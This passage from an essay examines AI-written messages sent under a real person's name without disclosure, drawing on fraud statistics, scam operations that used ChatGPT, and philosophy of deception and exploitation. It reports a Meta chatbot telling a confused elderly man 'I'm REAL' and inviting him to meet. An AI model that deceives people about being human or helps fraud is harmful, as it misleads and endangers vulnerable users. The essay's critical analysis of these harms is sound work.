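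It is hard to predict how disclosing that a message comes from an AI would affect compliance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But that research concerns messages meant to persuade, and a good argument for a policy is equally good whoever makes it. "It would mean a lot to me if you came" gives the reader a reason to come only if someone would care whether they came. Disclosure might therefore make a large difference to requests for a personal favour but little to requests backed by facts, so researchers should test both.

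The experiment would need far more than 22 people. If 18% of one group did as they were asked, researchers would need about 540 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25% in the other. At five minutes per message, the creator would spend about 45 hours writing to her group. After telling the second group the truth, the researchers would also have to offer to return their donations.

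## Who is vulnerable and what harm has been shown

Warnings about AI companions and romance fraud usually concern people who are lonely, confused, very young or recently bereaved, and seldom mention devoted fans. These warnings treat vulnerability as a trait that a person brings to every conversation for years, or at least for months in the case of grief.

Anyone can also become vulnerable through their position in a relationship. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people are vulnerable to someone in particular, with respect to something in particular. A patient depends on her surgeon during an operation, even if she is otherwise tough. A healthy fan with plenty of friends is in a similar position towards a singer if he cares far more about her regard than she does about his. The sociologist Willard Waller, who studied dating among students in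 the 1930s, described the result as the principle of least interest, which says that whoever cares less about continuing a relationship can set its terms.

Creators depend on their fans mostly as a group. A creator with 5,000 subscribers who all pay the same fee loses 0.02% of her subscription income if she blocks one. A big spender on a small account is an exception, and could bargain with the creator if he knew how much of her income he supplied.

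### Traits, positions and the evidence for each

Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant link between social deficiencies and the strength of parasocial relationships, so loneliness is a poor guide to who has a bond that somebody could exploit, though it may be a better guide to who gets hurt. The best evidence comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed 4,076 users, and ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT over 28 days.

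Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported socialising less. People who were lonelier at the start of the trial tended to have worse well-being at the end.

All these participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the findings apply only indirectly to someone who thinks a singer is writing to him. The findings also don't show that heavy use made anyone dependent. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT and different instructions, but participants largely decided how long to spend on it. Somebody may talk to ChatGPT more because her friends have moved away.

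The evidence is stronger that failing judgement makes people vulnerable. Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years. They reported in 2019 that those who were less wary of scams at the start were more likely to develop Alzheimer's dementia. The early stages of the disease may therefore make people easier to deceive well before a doctor diagnoses it.

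Age also matters, though the reasons are unclear. Americans over 60 lost $584 million to romance fraud in 2025, according to Techlicious, or 63% of the total the FBI recorded. Their larger savings probably don't fully explain this, because savings should raise their share of losses from every kind of fraud, and their share for all online crime was only 37%. Widowhood and scammers' choice of targets could explain part of the difference. Older people are not easier to fool in every respect. In recent data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, people in their twenties who reported a fraud were more likely to have lost money than people in their seventies.

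Many victims have none of these traits. Gressel and colleagues recruited their WhatsApp volunteers from a university community and related networks, and nearly half installed an app at the request of an AI they took for a friend. Criminals don't always look for lonely people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam that aimed its advertisements at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, interests that suggest wealth more than loneliness.

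People don't need any special weakness to be deceived. It is harder to show that depending on someone makes a person vulnerable, because researchers would have to measure how unequal a bond is and check whether that inequality predicts harm. Most likely, almost anyone with a one-sided bond can be exploited through it, and illness, age or loneliness makes the damage worse.

### Money lost to fraud

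Money lost to fraud is the best-documented harm because governments track it. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $929 million to confidence and romance fraud and $797.9 million to criminals posing as government officials.

According to the FTC (2026), Americans made more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 and lost $3.5 billion to them. The agency's page gives romance losses as $1.48 million, an obvious slip for billion. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports losses of $1.16 billion for the first nine months alone. The FTC collects reports from other government agencies, so its totals may overlap with the FBI's and the two should not be added together.

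The FTC puts the loss at $2,020 per person. This must be a median, because $1.16 billion divided among the 55,604 complaints in those nine months comes to nearly $21,000 each. Half the victims lost about $2,000 or less, while a minority lost far more.

In 2025 the FBI also began recording which complaints mentioned AI. The table combines IC3's totals with the AI figures that PPC Land reports from the same FBI data.

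| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| All online crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

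The 2% figure for romance fraud is a very poor measure of how often romance scammers use AI. IC3 applies the AI tag only if the complainant mentions AI, and a victim who thought he was writing to a woman has no reason to mention it. More convincing AI will therefore be counted less often. By contrast, all the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT daily.

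The count can also include scams that didn't use AI, since someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" fund might mention AI anyway. The totals don't separate cases where AI wrote the messages from cases where it made a photograph.

Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's AI figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the federation seems to have scaled up both FBI figures by the same factor. This would account for victims who never complained, but it would still miss those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

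### Scam networks that used ChatGPT

AI companies can see parts of a scam that victims can't, because scammers do some of their work in the companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that the company banned after a lead from WhatsApp. The network was probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian city with a history of scam compounds. Its workers used ChatGPT to create false identities and to write and translate messages to targets. Some courted people at length, some used dating profiles to steer people toward fake investments, and others posed as police officers collecting fines.

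In this case, AI produced messages, and people chose what to ask for and what to send. The workers may have been victims too. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs, which promised flights, meals and visas, and to keep records of employees' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape.

The scam aimed at Indonesian men was more automated. Its advertisements led to an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram, where some replies were automated and others came from human operators using ChatGPT. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill" and blocked the man afterwards.

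These women did not exist, so their messages fall outside the definition of simulated personal attention. Another operation in OpenAI's February report came closer to meeting it, because its workers impersonated real lawyers as well as invented ones. They wrote to people who had already lost money to fraud and offered to recover it for a fee. The recent fraud had made these people vulnerable, whatever they were like before.

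OpenAI's evidence is mostly what the scammers typed. From this the company estimates that the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but it couldn't verify the losses. It is also unclear how much AI helped the scammers. OpenAI thinks that scammers' success depends a lot on how they reach their targets, for example through well-aimed advertising, however much AI they use. This is plausible, but OpenAI sells the AI and so has an interest in that conclusion.

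### Three cases and the part AI played

#### Big sis Billie

Thongbue "Bue" Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, received messages from "Big sis Billie", a Meta AI chatbot. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes his case using the chat transcript and interviews with his family. Bue had a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening.

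Billie was a Facebook Messenger chatbot that Meta had developed from an earlier character that used the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Bue's first message was the letter "T", and the chatbot answered flirtatiously. He told it about his stroke and said he was confused. When it professed feelings for him, he suggested meeting before going any further, and it proposed that weekend. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL", and later gave him a New York address and a door code.

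On 25 March his wife hid his phone and his son called the police, who could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. He set off for the station that evening, fell in the dark near a car park, and died three days later from his injuries.

Billie was an invented character, and Horwitz reports no sign that Bue mistook it for Jenner, whose picture Meta had by then replaced. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, close to a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Bue's daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real.

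Bue was out that evening because he believed a woman was expecting him, though a confused man might have fallen on any evening walk. The whole transcript runs to about a thousand words, so it took neither months of use nor a deep attachment to put him in danger. How often such things happen can't be judged from one death.

Meta's internal rules, which Reuters saw, did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real people. They also allowed romantic conversations with children, a permission Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. The evidence of harm to children is more limited than the alarm might suggest, and includes allegations that no court had tested at the time of Horwitz's Reuters report. In one lawsuit, a Florida mother alleges that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused her 14-year-old son's suicide.

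#### The fake footballer

Federal prosecutors in Oregon allege that a 35-year-old man defrauded women he met on dating apps by posing as a wide receiver for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, or as a rich Swiss property developer. An 18-year-old allegedly acted as his financial adviser. Prada (2026), in *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*, reports that, according to prosecutors, the scheme began in 2022 and took $1.3 million from at least 26 women, an average of $50,000 each. Police arrested both men in August 2026. They face charges of conspiracy and wire fraud, according to KTVU's *Man accused of posing as San Francisco 49er to scam women* (2026). Nothing in the reports suggests that AI wrote the messages to the women.

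The man had filled social media with pictures and stories of himself as a player. When women looked him up, Google's AI overview, the summary that appears above search results, apparently repeated his claim as fact. He then posted screenshots of the summary. Looking him up was a sensible precaution, but it made the lie more convincing.

This case is almost the reverse of simulated personal attention, because the man lied about who he was but did give the women his attention, whatever his motives. But fans might also use an AI search summary to check whether an account belongs to a singer, and an impostor could prepare false evidence for them in the same way.

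#### Fans of adult creators

Impostors posing as adult creators have used AI to make pictures and voices, but it isn't known whether AI also writes their messages. Malwarebytes, summarising a USA Today investigation, describes a TikTok video of the creator Elaina St. James that someone made by animating a still photograph and cloning her voice. Her teeth were distorted in the video and her eyebrows didn't move. The impostors take payment through Cash App, whose transfers are very hard to reverse.

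In another case, AI's involvement is at most suspected. CeCe Rose, who has more than 2.2 million Instagram followers, says her team found 371 fake accounts using her identity in a single day. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Claims She's the 'Most Catfished Woman on the Internet'* (2026) adds that one fan allegedly lost $80,000. Criminals could set up such accounts using only copied photographs.

Creators also suffer from these frauds. They lose income that fans might have spent with them, and fans blame them for the theft. Jessieanna Campbell gets messages asking why she took someone's $150 and blocked him. Another creator has had angry fans come to her home and is sometimes afraid to go out.

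People suffered this kind of harm before AI could hold a conversation. FRONTLINE's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) is about a man called Hunter, whose photographs scammers have used in hundreds of fake profiles over more than eight years. Some of the people they deceived came looking for him.

### Secrets, time and other relationships

A fan who confides in a singer thinks only the singer will read his message. If an agency uses AI to answer him, the message may pass through the agency, the messaging software company and the company that runs the model. Concealing the AI may also encourage him to write more. Kleinert and colleagues' participants typed about 9% more when they thought their partner was human, though word count is a crude measure of how much they disclosed.

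Nobody has measured how often such confidences leak or are misused, but two facts suggest that the risk is serious. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, an AI companion site, including 1.9 million email addresses and users' sexual prompts, although those users knew they were dealing with an AI. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 complaints of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate material, although few of these may have involved a media figure.

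The evidence about lost time and relationships comes mainly from Phang and colleagues, and here too it is unclear whether heavy use causes people to see less of others. Messages not disclosed as AI-written might have a larger effect, because a man who thinks a singer is waiting for his answer may stay up or cancel dinner with a friend, while a ChatGPT user can log off at midnight without worrying that he has hurt anyone.

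### Finding out

Research on parasocial break-ups gives some idea of how a fan might feel on learning that AI wrote the messages he received. A parasocial break-up is the end of a one-sided bond, for example because a television series finishes. For a 2004 paper, Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite characters went off the air. They expected distress similar to that felt after an ordinary relationship ends. People who were anxious and clinging in close relationships expected the most distress.

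Keren Eyal and Cohen then surveyed 279 students after the last episode of the comedy *Friends*. The strength of a student's bond with a favourite character best predicted distress, and lonelier students also tended to be more upset. This fits the suggestion that loneliness is linked more to how much people suffer than to whether they form a bond. Changes to a chatbot can upset people even when they know it is an AI. In Phang and colleagues' survey, heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode reported slightly more distress than other users at changes such as a new voice or personality.

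The students lost the characters but still had their memories of the years they spent watching them. A fan who learns that a machine wrote the messages he received from a singer may also find that some of his memories are false, such as the memory that she wrote to him on the night his father died.

Romance fraud is probably a closer comparison. Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan interviewed 20 victims for a 2016 paper and described a "double hit" of losing both the money and the relationship. For most, the relationship was the worse loss, and many compared it to a death. Some could not separate the person they had loved from the criminal who had invented him. Most had not found a way to cope, and family and friends often didn't understand.

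Many victims learn about the fraud from somebody else. In 2025 an FBI programme called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. PPC Land reports that the programme has referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention. Many of these people faced financial ruin, so humiliation or heartbreak alone can't explain their despair.

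Unlike these victims, a fan of a real singer is attached to someone who exists. He can go on enjoying her songs, which may lessen the harm. But he can also feel personally betrayed by her, especially if she approved the messages.

### Comfort, and harm that nobody reports

Simulated attention may also help people, particularly those whom nobody else writes to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, another set of experiments led by Julian De Freitas, found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. A widower may be happier if he gets a message every evening asking whether he has eaten, even if it is sent in the name of a singer who has never heard of him.

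But people can get much of this comfort without being deceived. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, people who thought their partner was an AI still gained about 85% as much closeness as those who thought it was human. Only the extra comfort that comes from the false belief counts in favour of concealment, and it lasts only as long as the person doesn't find out. It could be larger for a fan than for a stranger, and someone who would never open an app labelled as AI might get no comfort without the deception.

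Nearly all the documented harm comes from fraud, in which somebody steals from the recipient, usually under a false identity. Harm from messages that a creator authorises without disclosing their true source has hardly been studied. Subscribers usually get the video they paid for, and the FBI and FTC figures have no separate category for people deceived about who wrote their messages. Subscribers can't complain if they never find out, and they may be too embarrassed to tell anyone if they do. Whether someone who never finds out has still been wronged is a moral question that complaint counts can't settle.

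The two subscribers who sued OnlyFans over chatters are an exception. 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking* reports that their class action accuses the site of allowing fraud by letting creators use agency chat services. The lawsuit alleges harm but does not measure it.

Even the financial loss is hard to define. Suppose a subscriber spends $200 in a year on messages he believes a creator wrote. If he would have paid $60 for the same messages with an honest AI label, the concealment cost him $140. If he would have paid nothing, it cost him the whole $200, and if he only wanted the videos, it may have cost him nothing. Agencies that have replaced chatters with software could compare spending, cancellations and refund requests before and after the switch. They could also see what happened on accounts that later told subscribers about the AI.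 But they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

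## Whether the recipient is deceived and exploited

Refund figures could not show whether an agency had wronged the subscribers who never found out about the AI. The argument that it had wronged them has five premises:

1. A message in a person's own name, addressed to one recipient, conveys that this person attended to the recipient.
2. When a machine wrote the message and that person never read what the recipient wrote, this is false.
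3. The sender knows that the recipient would respond differently if he knew.
4. The sender gains from the false belief.
5. The recipient has not agreed to this.

Therefore the sender wrongs the recipient, even if every sentence is pleasant and the truth never comes out.

"The sender" here means whoever arranges for the message to go out, whether the creator or an agency that runs her account. Premises 1 to 3 amount to a charge of deception. The sender's gain adds a charge of exploitation, and the sender can't offer the usual excuse that the recipient agreed.

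### What counts as deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, "How did your driving test go?" can't be a lie, because a question isn't a statement. "I read your letter twice" could be one, but it is hard to say who told it, because a model generated the sentence and perhaps nobody at the agency ever saw it. People can lie through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine, but they choose those answers themselves.

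On one common definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something false, or to go on believing it, while knowing or believing that it is false. Deception doesn't require a statement. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as though going on holiday, to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive, and so can a greeting, as when someone calls a celebrity by her first name so that bystanders will think the two are friends.

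An agency can therefore deceive fans without choosing or reading any of the messages. It does so if it sets up the software to make fans think the singer is writing to them, and they believe it. Grey did not know that her TikTok account was answering Jessica, so she intended nothing and deceived nobody in this sense. If she had found the conversation and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, she would have begun to deceive Jessica.

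Some operators might hope to stay honest by forbidding the software to state anything false, so that it asks about a subscriber's dog but never claims that the creator remembered it. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone this way is any better than lying. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it is no better, other things being equal. Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse, because listeners have to trust both what a speaker says and what she implies, and a misleader abuses both kinds of trust while a liar abuses only one. Webber (2023), who sets out the dispute, thinks lying is generally worse. The dispute affects how bad the operator's conduct is, but all three treat deliberate misleading as deception.

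### False signs of feeling

A chatbot that writes "I missed you" might seem deceptive whoever it claims to be, since most people doubt that a machine can miss anybody. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot can misrepresent things. It can give a false impression of the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about his health. It can suggest that it has a feeling or ability it lacks. Or it can hide an ability it has, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming with a hidden camera.

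Danaher argues that a robot's show of feeling is usually not deceptive. Nobody can directly check that a partner's love is real, so people have to judge by behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, Danaher thinks its users are justified in treating the care as genuine. Many people reject this, including the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who insists that simulated love is never love. The disagreement matters a great deal for openly artificial companions.

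Danaher's defence of robot friends matters much less for simulated personal attention, where "I missed you" is a claim about the singer. She is a person outside the machine, so the message is like the medical robot's false diagnosis, and Danaher holds robots to the same rules as people in such cases. Someone could accept his whole defence and still object to a false message in a singer's name.

Danaher criticizes concealed abilities most harshly, and calls it betrayal to use them against a companion's own user. This idea of betrayal comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts "thin" relations, such as a purchase, with "thick" ones, such as friendship, which rest on shared memories and a sense of belonging and carry duties of loyalty. A fan's relation with a singer who has never heard of him looks thin, because they share very little. But Danaher argues that a company that markets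 a robot as a friend can't escape a friend's duties by pointing out that it is a robot. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that trains its chatters to make fans confide in a creator, or that uses software to collect personal details for later sales.

### Everyone knows that stars have staff

Few people think that a president writes all his own speeches or that a film star signs every photograph. If people read messages from a star's account with the same understanding, they won't take a message as evidence that the star paid attention to them personally.

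Philosophers recognise a similar exception for polite formulas. A servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" has not lied, on the traditional definition, if both understand this to mean that she doesn't want company. If every fan took "I loved your letter" to mean that the office had received it, that sentence would deceive nobody either.

But both sides have to know the convention. In December 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, admitted that he had not personally signed condolence letters to the families of more than 1,000 troops killed in action. The families presumably knew he had staff, but some were furious, and he promised to sign every letter himself from then on. In 2022 the publisher Simon & Schuster refunded people who had paid about $600 each for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan, after buyers compared copies and realised that a machine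 had signed them.

Speechwriting is also a poor comparison because a president who delivers a speech adopts its words as his own, and no one in the crowd infers that he has been thinking about them in particular. A question about a fan's driving test invites that inference, even if she had assumed that staff handle the singer's post. Few people suspect AI unless somebody mentions it.

An agency would lose little by disclosing how its messages are written if fans already knew, so its reluctance suggests that they don't. This isn't proof, since a label might spoil the mood even for fans who do know, much as a caption reading "actor" would spoil a film. But an agency that has its software collect and repeat fans' personal details is discouraging them from assuming that staff wrote the message.

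The first premise therefore holds only for messages whose content or setting gives the particular recipient reason to infer personal attention. It could stop holding for many of these messages if people came to expect AI.

### A delegate can speak for the sender

When an ambassador accepts an invitation on her government's behalf, the government has accepted it. An agency that has a singer's permission to send messages in her name might argue that the messages are likewise the singer's.

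For some messages this is right. A delegate can thank, promise or accept in someone's name, because these acts require only that person's authority. But "I read your letter on the train and cried" reports an event, and authorizing the message doesn't make the report true. The singer may also care sincerely about her fans as a group and tell her clone to be kind to them. That would make "I'm grateful for all of you" true, but not "I was worried about you on Tuesday".

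A bolder reply is that the clone is part of the singer. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook as readily as other people recall it. If a clone's notes about a fan were part of the singer's memory, she would remember his driving test. But Otto carries his notebook everywhere, trusts it and acts on it. A singer who never opens her clone's notes can't act on them, and she wouldn't know who the fan was if they met backstage.

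Danaher suggests asking whose motives a deceptive robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane on behalf of the handsome Christian, with Christian's agreement. During a siege, Cyrano writes to her twice a day, far more often than Christian realises. Christian's permission doesn't make letters he has never seen his own, but they do express somebody's real feelings for Roxane, because Cyrano loves her. Messages from an agency's software can't be defended this way, since the agency runs the software to increase sales.

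### Some fans would rather not know

Some subscribers would carry on as before if they learned that AI wrote their messages, so the third premise is false of them. But a fan who would rather not know usually expects the answer to spoil something, so his reluctance is evidence that he would respond differently.

Philosophers have debated, mostly in relation to sex, how much a hidden fact has to matter for the deception to be seriously wrong. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong whenever the deception concerns a deal breaker, a fact that would have made the person refuse. Even a lie about one's profession can qualify. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, call the more widely held view the Lenient Thesis. It holds that misleading a sexual partner about certain personal features, such as natural hair colour,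 occupation or romantic intentions, is only a minor wrong. *Consent and Deception* defends a lenient view and holds that deceptions also differ in seriousness in other areas of life.

A real case makes the Lenient Thesis harder to accept. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* describes Ana Margarita Martinez, who married a man in Florida she believed was a fellow Cuban dissident. He disappeared, then turned up on television in Havana as a spy sent to infiltrate the dissidents. Martinez sued the Cuban government for non-consensual sex. Her husband had lied about his occupation and, presumably, his romantic intentions, yet few people would call this a minor wrong.

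Paying for messages or confiding in someone is usually much less serious than sex, but here too a person agrees because of a false belief. On Dougherty's approach, a subscriber's agreement is invalid if AI authorship would have been a deal breaker for him. On the lenient approach, more depends on what the deception was about. *Not What I Agreed To* notes that many people find deception about identity far worse than deception about tastes or interests. Being wrong about who is reading your messages seems closer to being wrong about someone's identity than about their hair colour, so a lenient philosopher might well take it seriously.

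An agency usually can't tell which of its subscribers would mind. It is like a restaurant that puts beef stock in the vegetable soup without telling anyone. Most diners may not care, but the restaurant has deceived the vegetarians, and not knowing who they are doesn't excuse it.

### The fan gains too

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. By that reasoning, recipients could be exploited even though many of them get comfort or pleasure from these messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), which defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than she would have been at a fair price.

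So a fan's comfort doesn't settle whether he was exploited unless we can compare his deal with a fair one. Wertheimer proposed using the price in a competitive market where both sides are informed and neither is under undue pressure. Suppose a subscriber pays $40 for a month of messages that he thinks a singer writes. He would value messages from her at $100 and messages openly written by AI at $15. Competing sellers would offer the AI messages for $7.

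| What he gets | He pays | Worth to him | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages openly written by AI | $7 | $15 | +$8 |
| Concealed AI messages, at the value he would give them if he knew | $40 | $15 | −$25 |
| Concealed AI messages, at the value he gives them while he believes | $40 | $100 | +$60 |

If the value of the messages depends on his informed judgement, he would have been better off buying nothing, and the agency has simply harmed him. If it depends on his feelings at the time, he does better than under the honest deal, and the comparison reveals no unfairness. The appeal to comfort therefore works only if the messages are valued according to his false belief.

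A buyer's satisfaction with a used car doesn't excuse the seller's fraud. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* describes a seller who winds back an odometer from 90,000 miles to 50,000. The buyer might love the car for years, but he still didn't get what he paid for, and the fraud made his consent invalid. The fan's case differs because the feeling of comfort is part of what he wants, but he could probably have had much of that comfort from an openly labelled AI.

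The prices in the table are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because a particular singer's attention has only one seller. But a deal can also be unfair because of how it came about, whatever the price. It is unfair for a seller to gain an advantage in knowledge by deceiving the customer, though knowing more than a customer is not always unfair, as when professors charge for what they know.

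#### Dependence

Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* starts from people's dependence on one another rather than from prices. He argues that people owe special duties to anyone who is particularly vulnerable to their choices, even if they have promised nothing. In later work he listed four conditions that make a dependent person exploitable: the relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, only the stronger party can provide it, and the stronger party is free to give or withhold it.

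A fan's relationship with a singer clearly meets three of these conditions. Need is the doubtful one, since most fans want a singer's regard but can live without it. Someone who is isolated or ill may come much closer to needing it. When a patient writes to his own doctor about frightening symptoms, their relationship may meet all four conditions. A false "I've looked at your results" would then exploit him on Goodin's account if the practice gains from it.

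*Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) objects that duties of this kind, which apply however someone came to be at a disadvantage, can themselves be exploited. If a singer owed something to everyone who became attached to her, fans could impose duties on her by growing more attached. This is a good objection to a duty to write back, but it has little force against a duty not to fake her attention, since that duty requires no action from her however many fans she has.

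### Paying for a fantasy

The older Stanford entry also quotes a strip club owner, who said that if the club exploited anyone, it was "the guys buying into the fantasy of she really likes me". Most of these customers presumably know the affection is an act, and by paying for an act they agree to it. People who buy a ticket to a magic show want the magician to fool them. In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) uses stage magic and performance to think about the illusions that computer games and talking machines create.

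People at a magic show have agreed to be fooled by the tricks on stage, but that doesn't give the magician permission to deceive them about the price of a hotel room. A subscriber's agreement has limits too. He may understand that a creator who calls him darling is acting, and still assume that she is typing the messages herself. Unlike a customer in a club, who can see that the dancer is in the room, he can't see who is typing.

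A subscriber could also agree to this pretence. The site might ask him whether AI may write some of the messages without his being told which ones. Researchers sometimes do something similar when they tell volunteers beforehand that part of a study will involve deception. If the subscriber consented, the argument would not apply to him. But he would then know that any message might come from a machine, which would weaken the effect of all of them. An agency therefore has a commercial reason not to ask.

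Goodin would add that an agreement can't settle everything the agency owes the recipient. Ethics of Global Responsibility's *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes him as saying that responsibilities towards a dependent person "both precede and constrain any bargain between the parties". If a confused and lonely man ticked the box without understanding it, the agency would still owe him some care.

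### Counterfeit people

Undisclosed AI messages might also wrong people who never receive one. In *The Atlantic* in May 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a sweeping argument of this kind against AI systems that pass for human. He called them "counterfeit people" and, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

Dennett expected counterfeit people, meaning AI systems that pass as human, to damage trust in general, as counterfeit money damages the trust on which trade depends. People find it almost impossible not to treat something that talks sensibly as a person. Companies and governments that controlled such systems could therefore hold people's attention and persuade them to accept policies that left them open to further manipulation. Dennett thought democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, so it might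 not survive. He wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, accepts that there is a risk but disputes the history and the politics. Rulers punished counterfeiting with death mainly because it threatened their power over money and taxes, and counterfeit coins often helped trade when good ones were scarce. Large democracies have never had well-informed voters, and rely on parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials to make up for what voters don't know. Schliesser's main worry is that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact and build a surveillance system that itself undermines trust.

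Danaher also replied to Dennett in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, published on Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher suggests that educated people may fear the technology partly because it threatens their own advantages, but concedes that this doesn't address the worry about manipulation. More usefully, the essay discusses a reader's distinction between two kinds of bad coin. Some contained too little precious metal, which made everyone suspicious of money. Others were sound but came from the wrong mint, which mostly cost the ruler revenue. Danaher adds that rulers often debased their own coins to pay for wars.

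A creator who authorises undisclosed AI replies resembles a ruler who debases the coinage. Her name on the message is genuine, but the message contains less of her attention than people think, and those who find out have reason to doubt the messages she really wrote. This supports Dennett's point about trust, because her permission doesn't prevent the damage. It doesn't show that democracy is in danger or that governments should ban clones. An openly labelled clone isn't counterfeit, since people can see that it is an AI.

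### Three hard cases

#### A condolence note with real grief behind it

A man hears that a colleague's mother has died. He is sorry but can't find the words, so he asks a model for a note, reads it carefully and sends it. The note tells his colleague that he is thinking of her, and he is. The second premise is false here because he has given her the attention the note conveys.

She may still wrongly believe that he found the words himself. This could matter to her, since people in the Taylor experiment thought less of a friend who had help with a message. Senders of greetings cards also use other people's words, but the printing makes that obvious. The man is rather like Christian, who did love Roxane but needed Cyrano's words to tell her. If he hides the help, the deception is small at most, and he gains little beyond seeming more eloquent than he is.

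Small changes would make the case much worse. If the model had invented a memory of the mother's kindness and he had left it in, he would have lied to a grieving woman. If he had set up an assistant to watch for news of deaths and write at once in his name, "I was so sorry to hear" would have been false when she read it, because he hadn't yet heard, even if he was upset to learn the news that evening.

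#### A fan who feels less lonely and never learns the truth

A widower exchanges messages with a singer's account every evening for ten years, unaware that AI writes all her messages. He sleeps better, sees his friends as often as before, and spends only what he can afford. He dies without finding out.

People who think that only experiences can be good or bad for someone will say that nothing bad happened to a recipient who never discovers the deception. Thomas Nagel rejected that view in a 1970 essay on death. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for them.

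The agency may have wronged the widower even if he was no worse off. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own sheets, and leaves no trace. The intruder has done you no harm, but he has used something of yours without permission. The agency used the widower's trust in much the same way.

The widower might have agreed if someone could have asked him without spoiling the effect. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives had been a simulation, and many said they would rather stay in it than return to reality. But others wanted to leave, and the agency couldn't know which the widower would have chosen. It also couldn't know at the start that he would never find out. If it writes to 100,000 fans and only 1% discover the truth, it has to justify the deception to 1,000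 people.

That doesn't mean someone should have told him. A daughter who discovered the truth in his last week might be right to say nothing, because by then the news could only hurt him, but the agency would still be at fault for starting the deception.

#### A clone whose model has died

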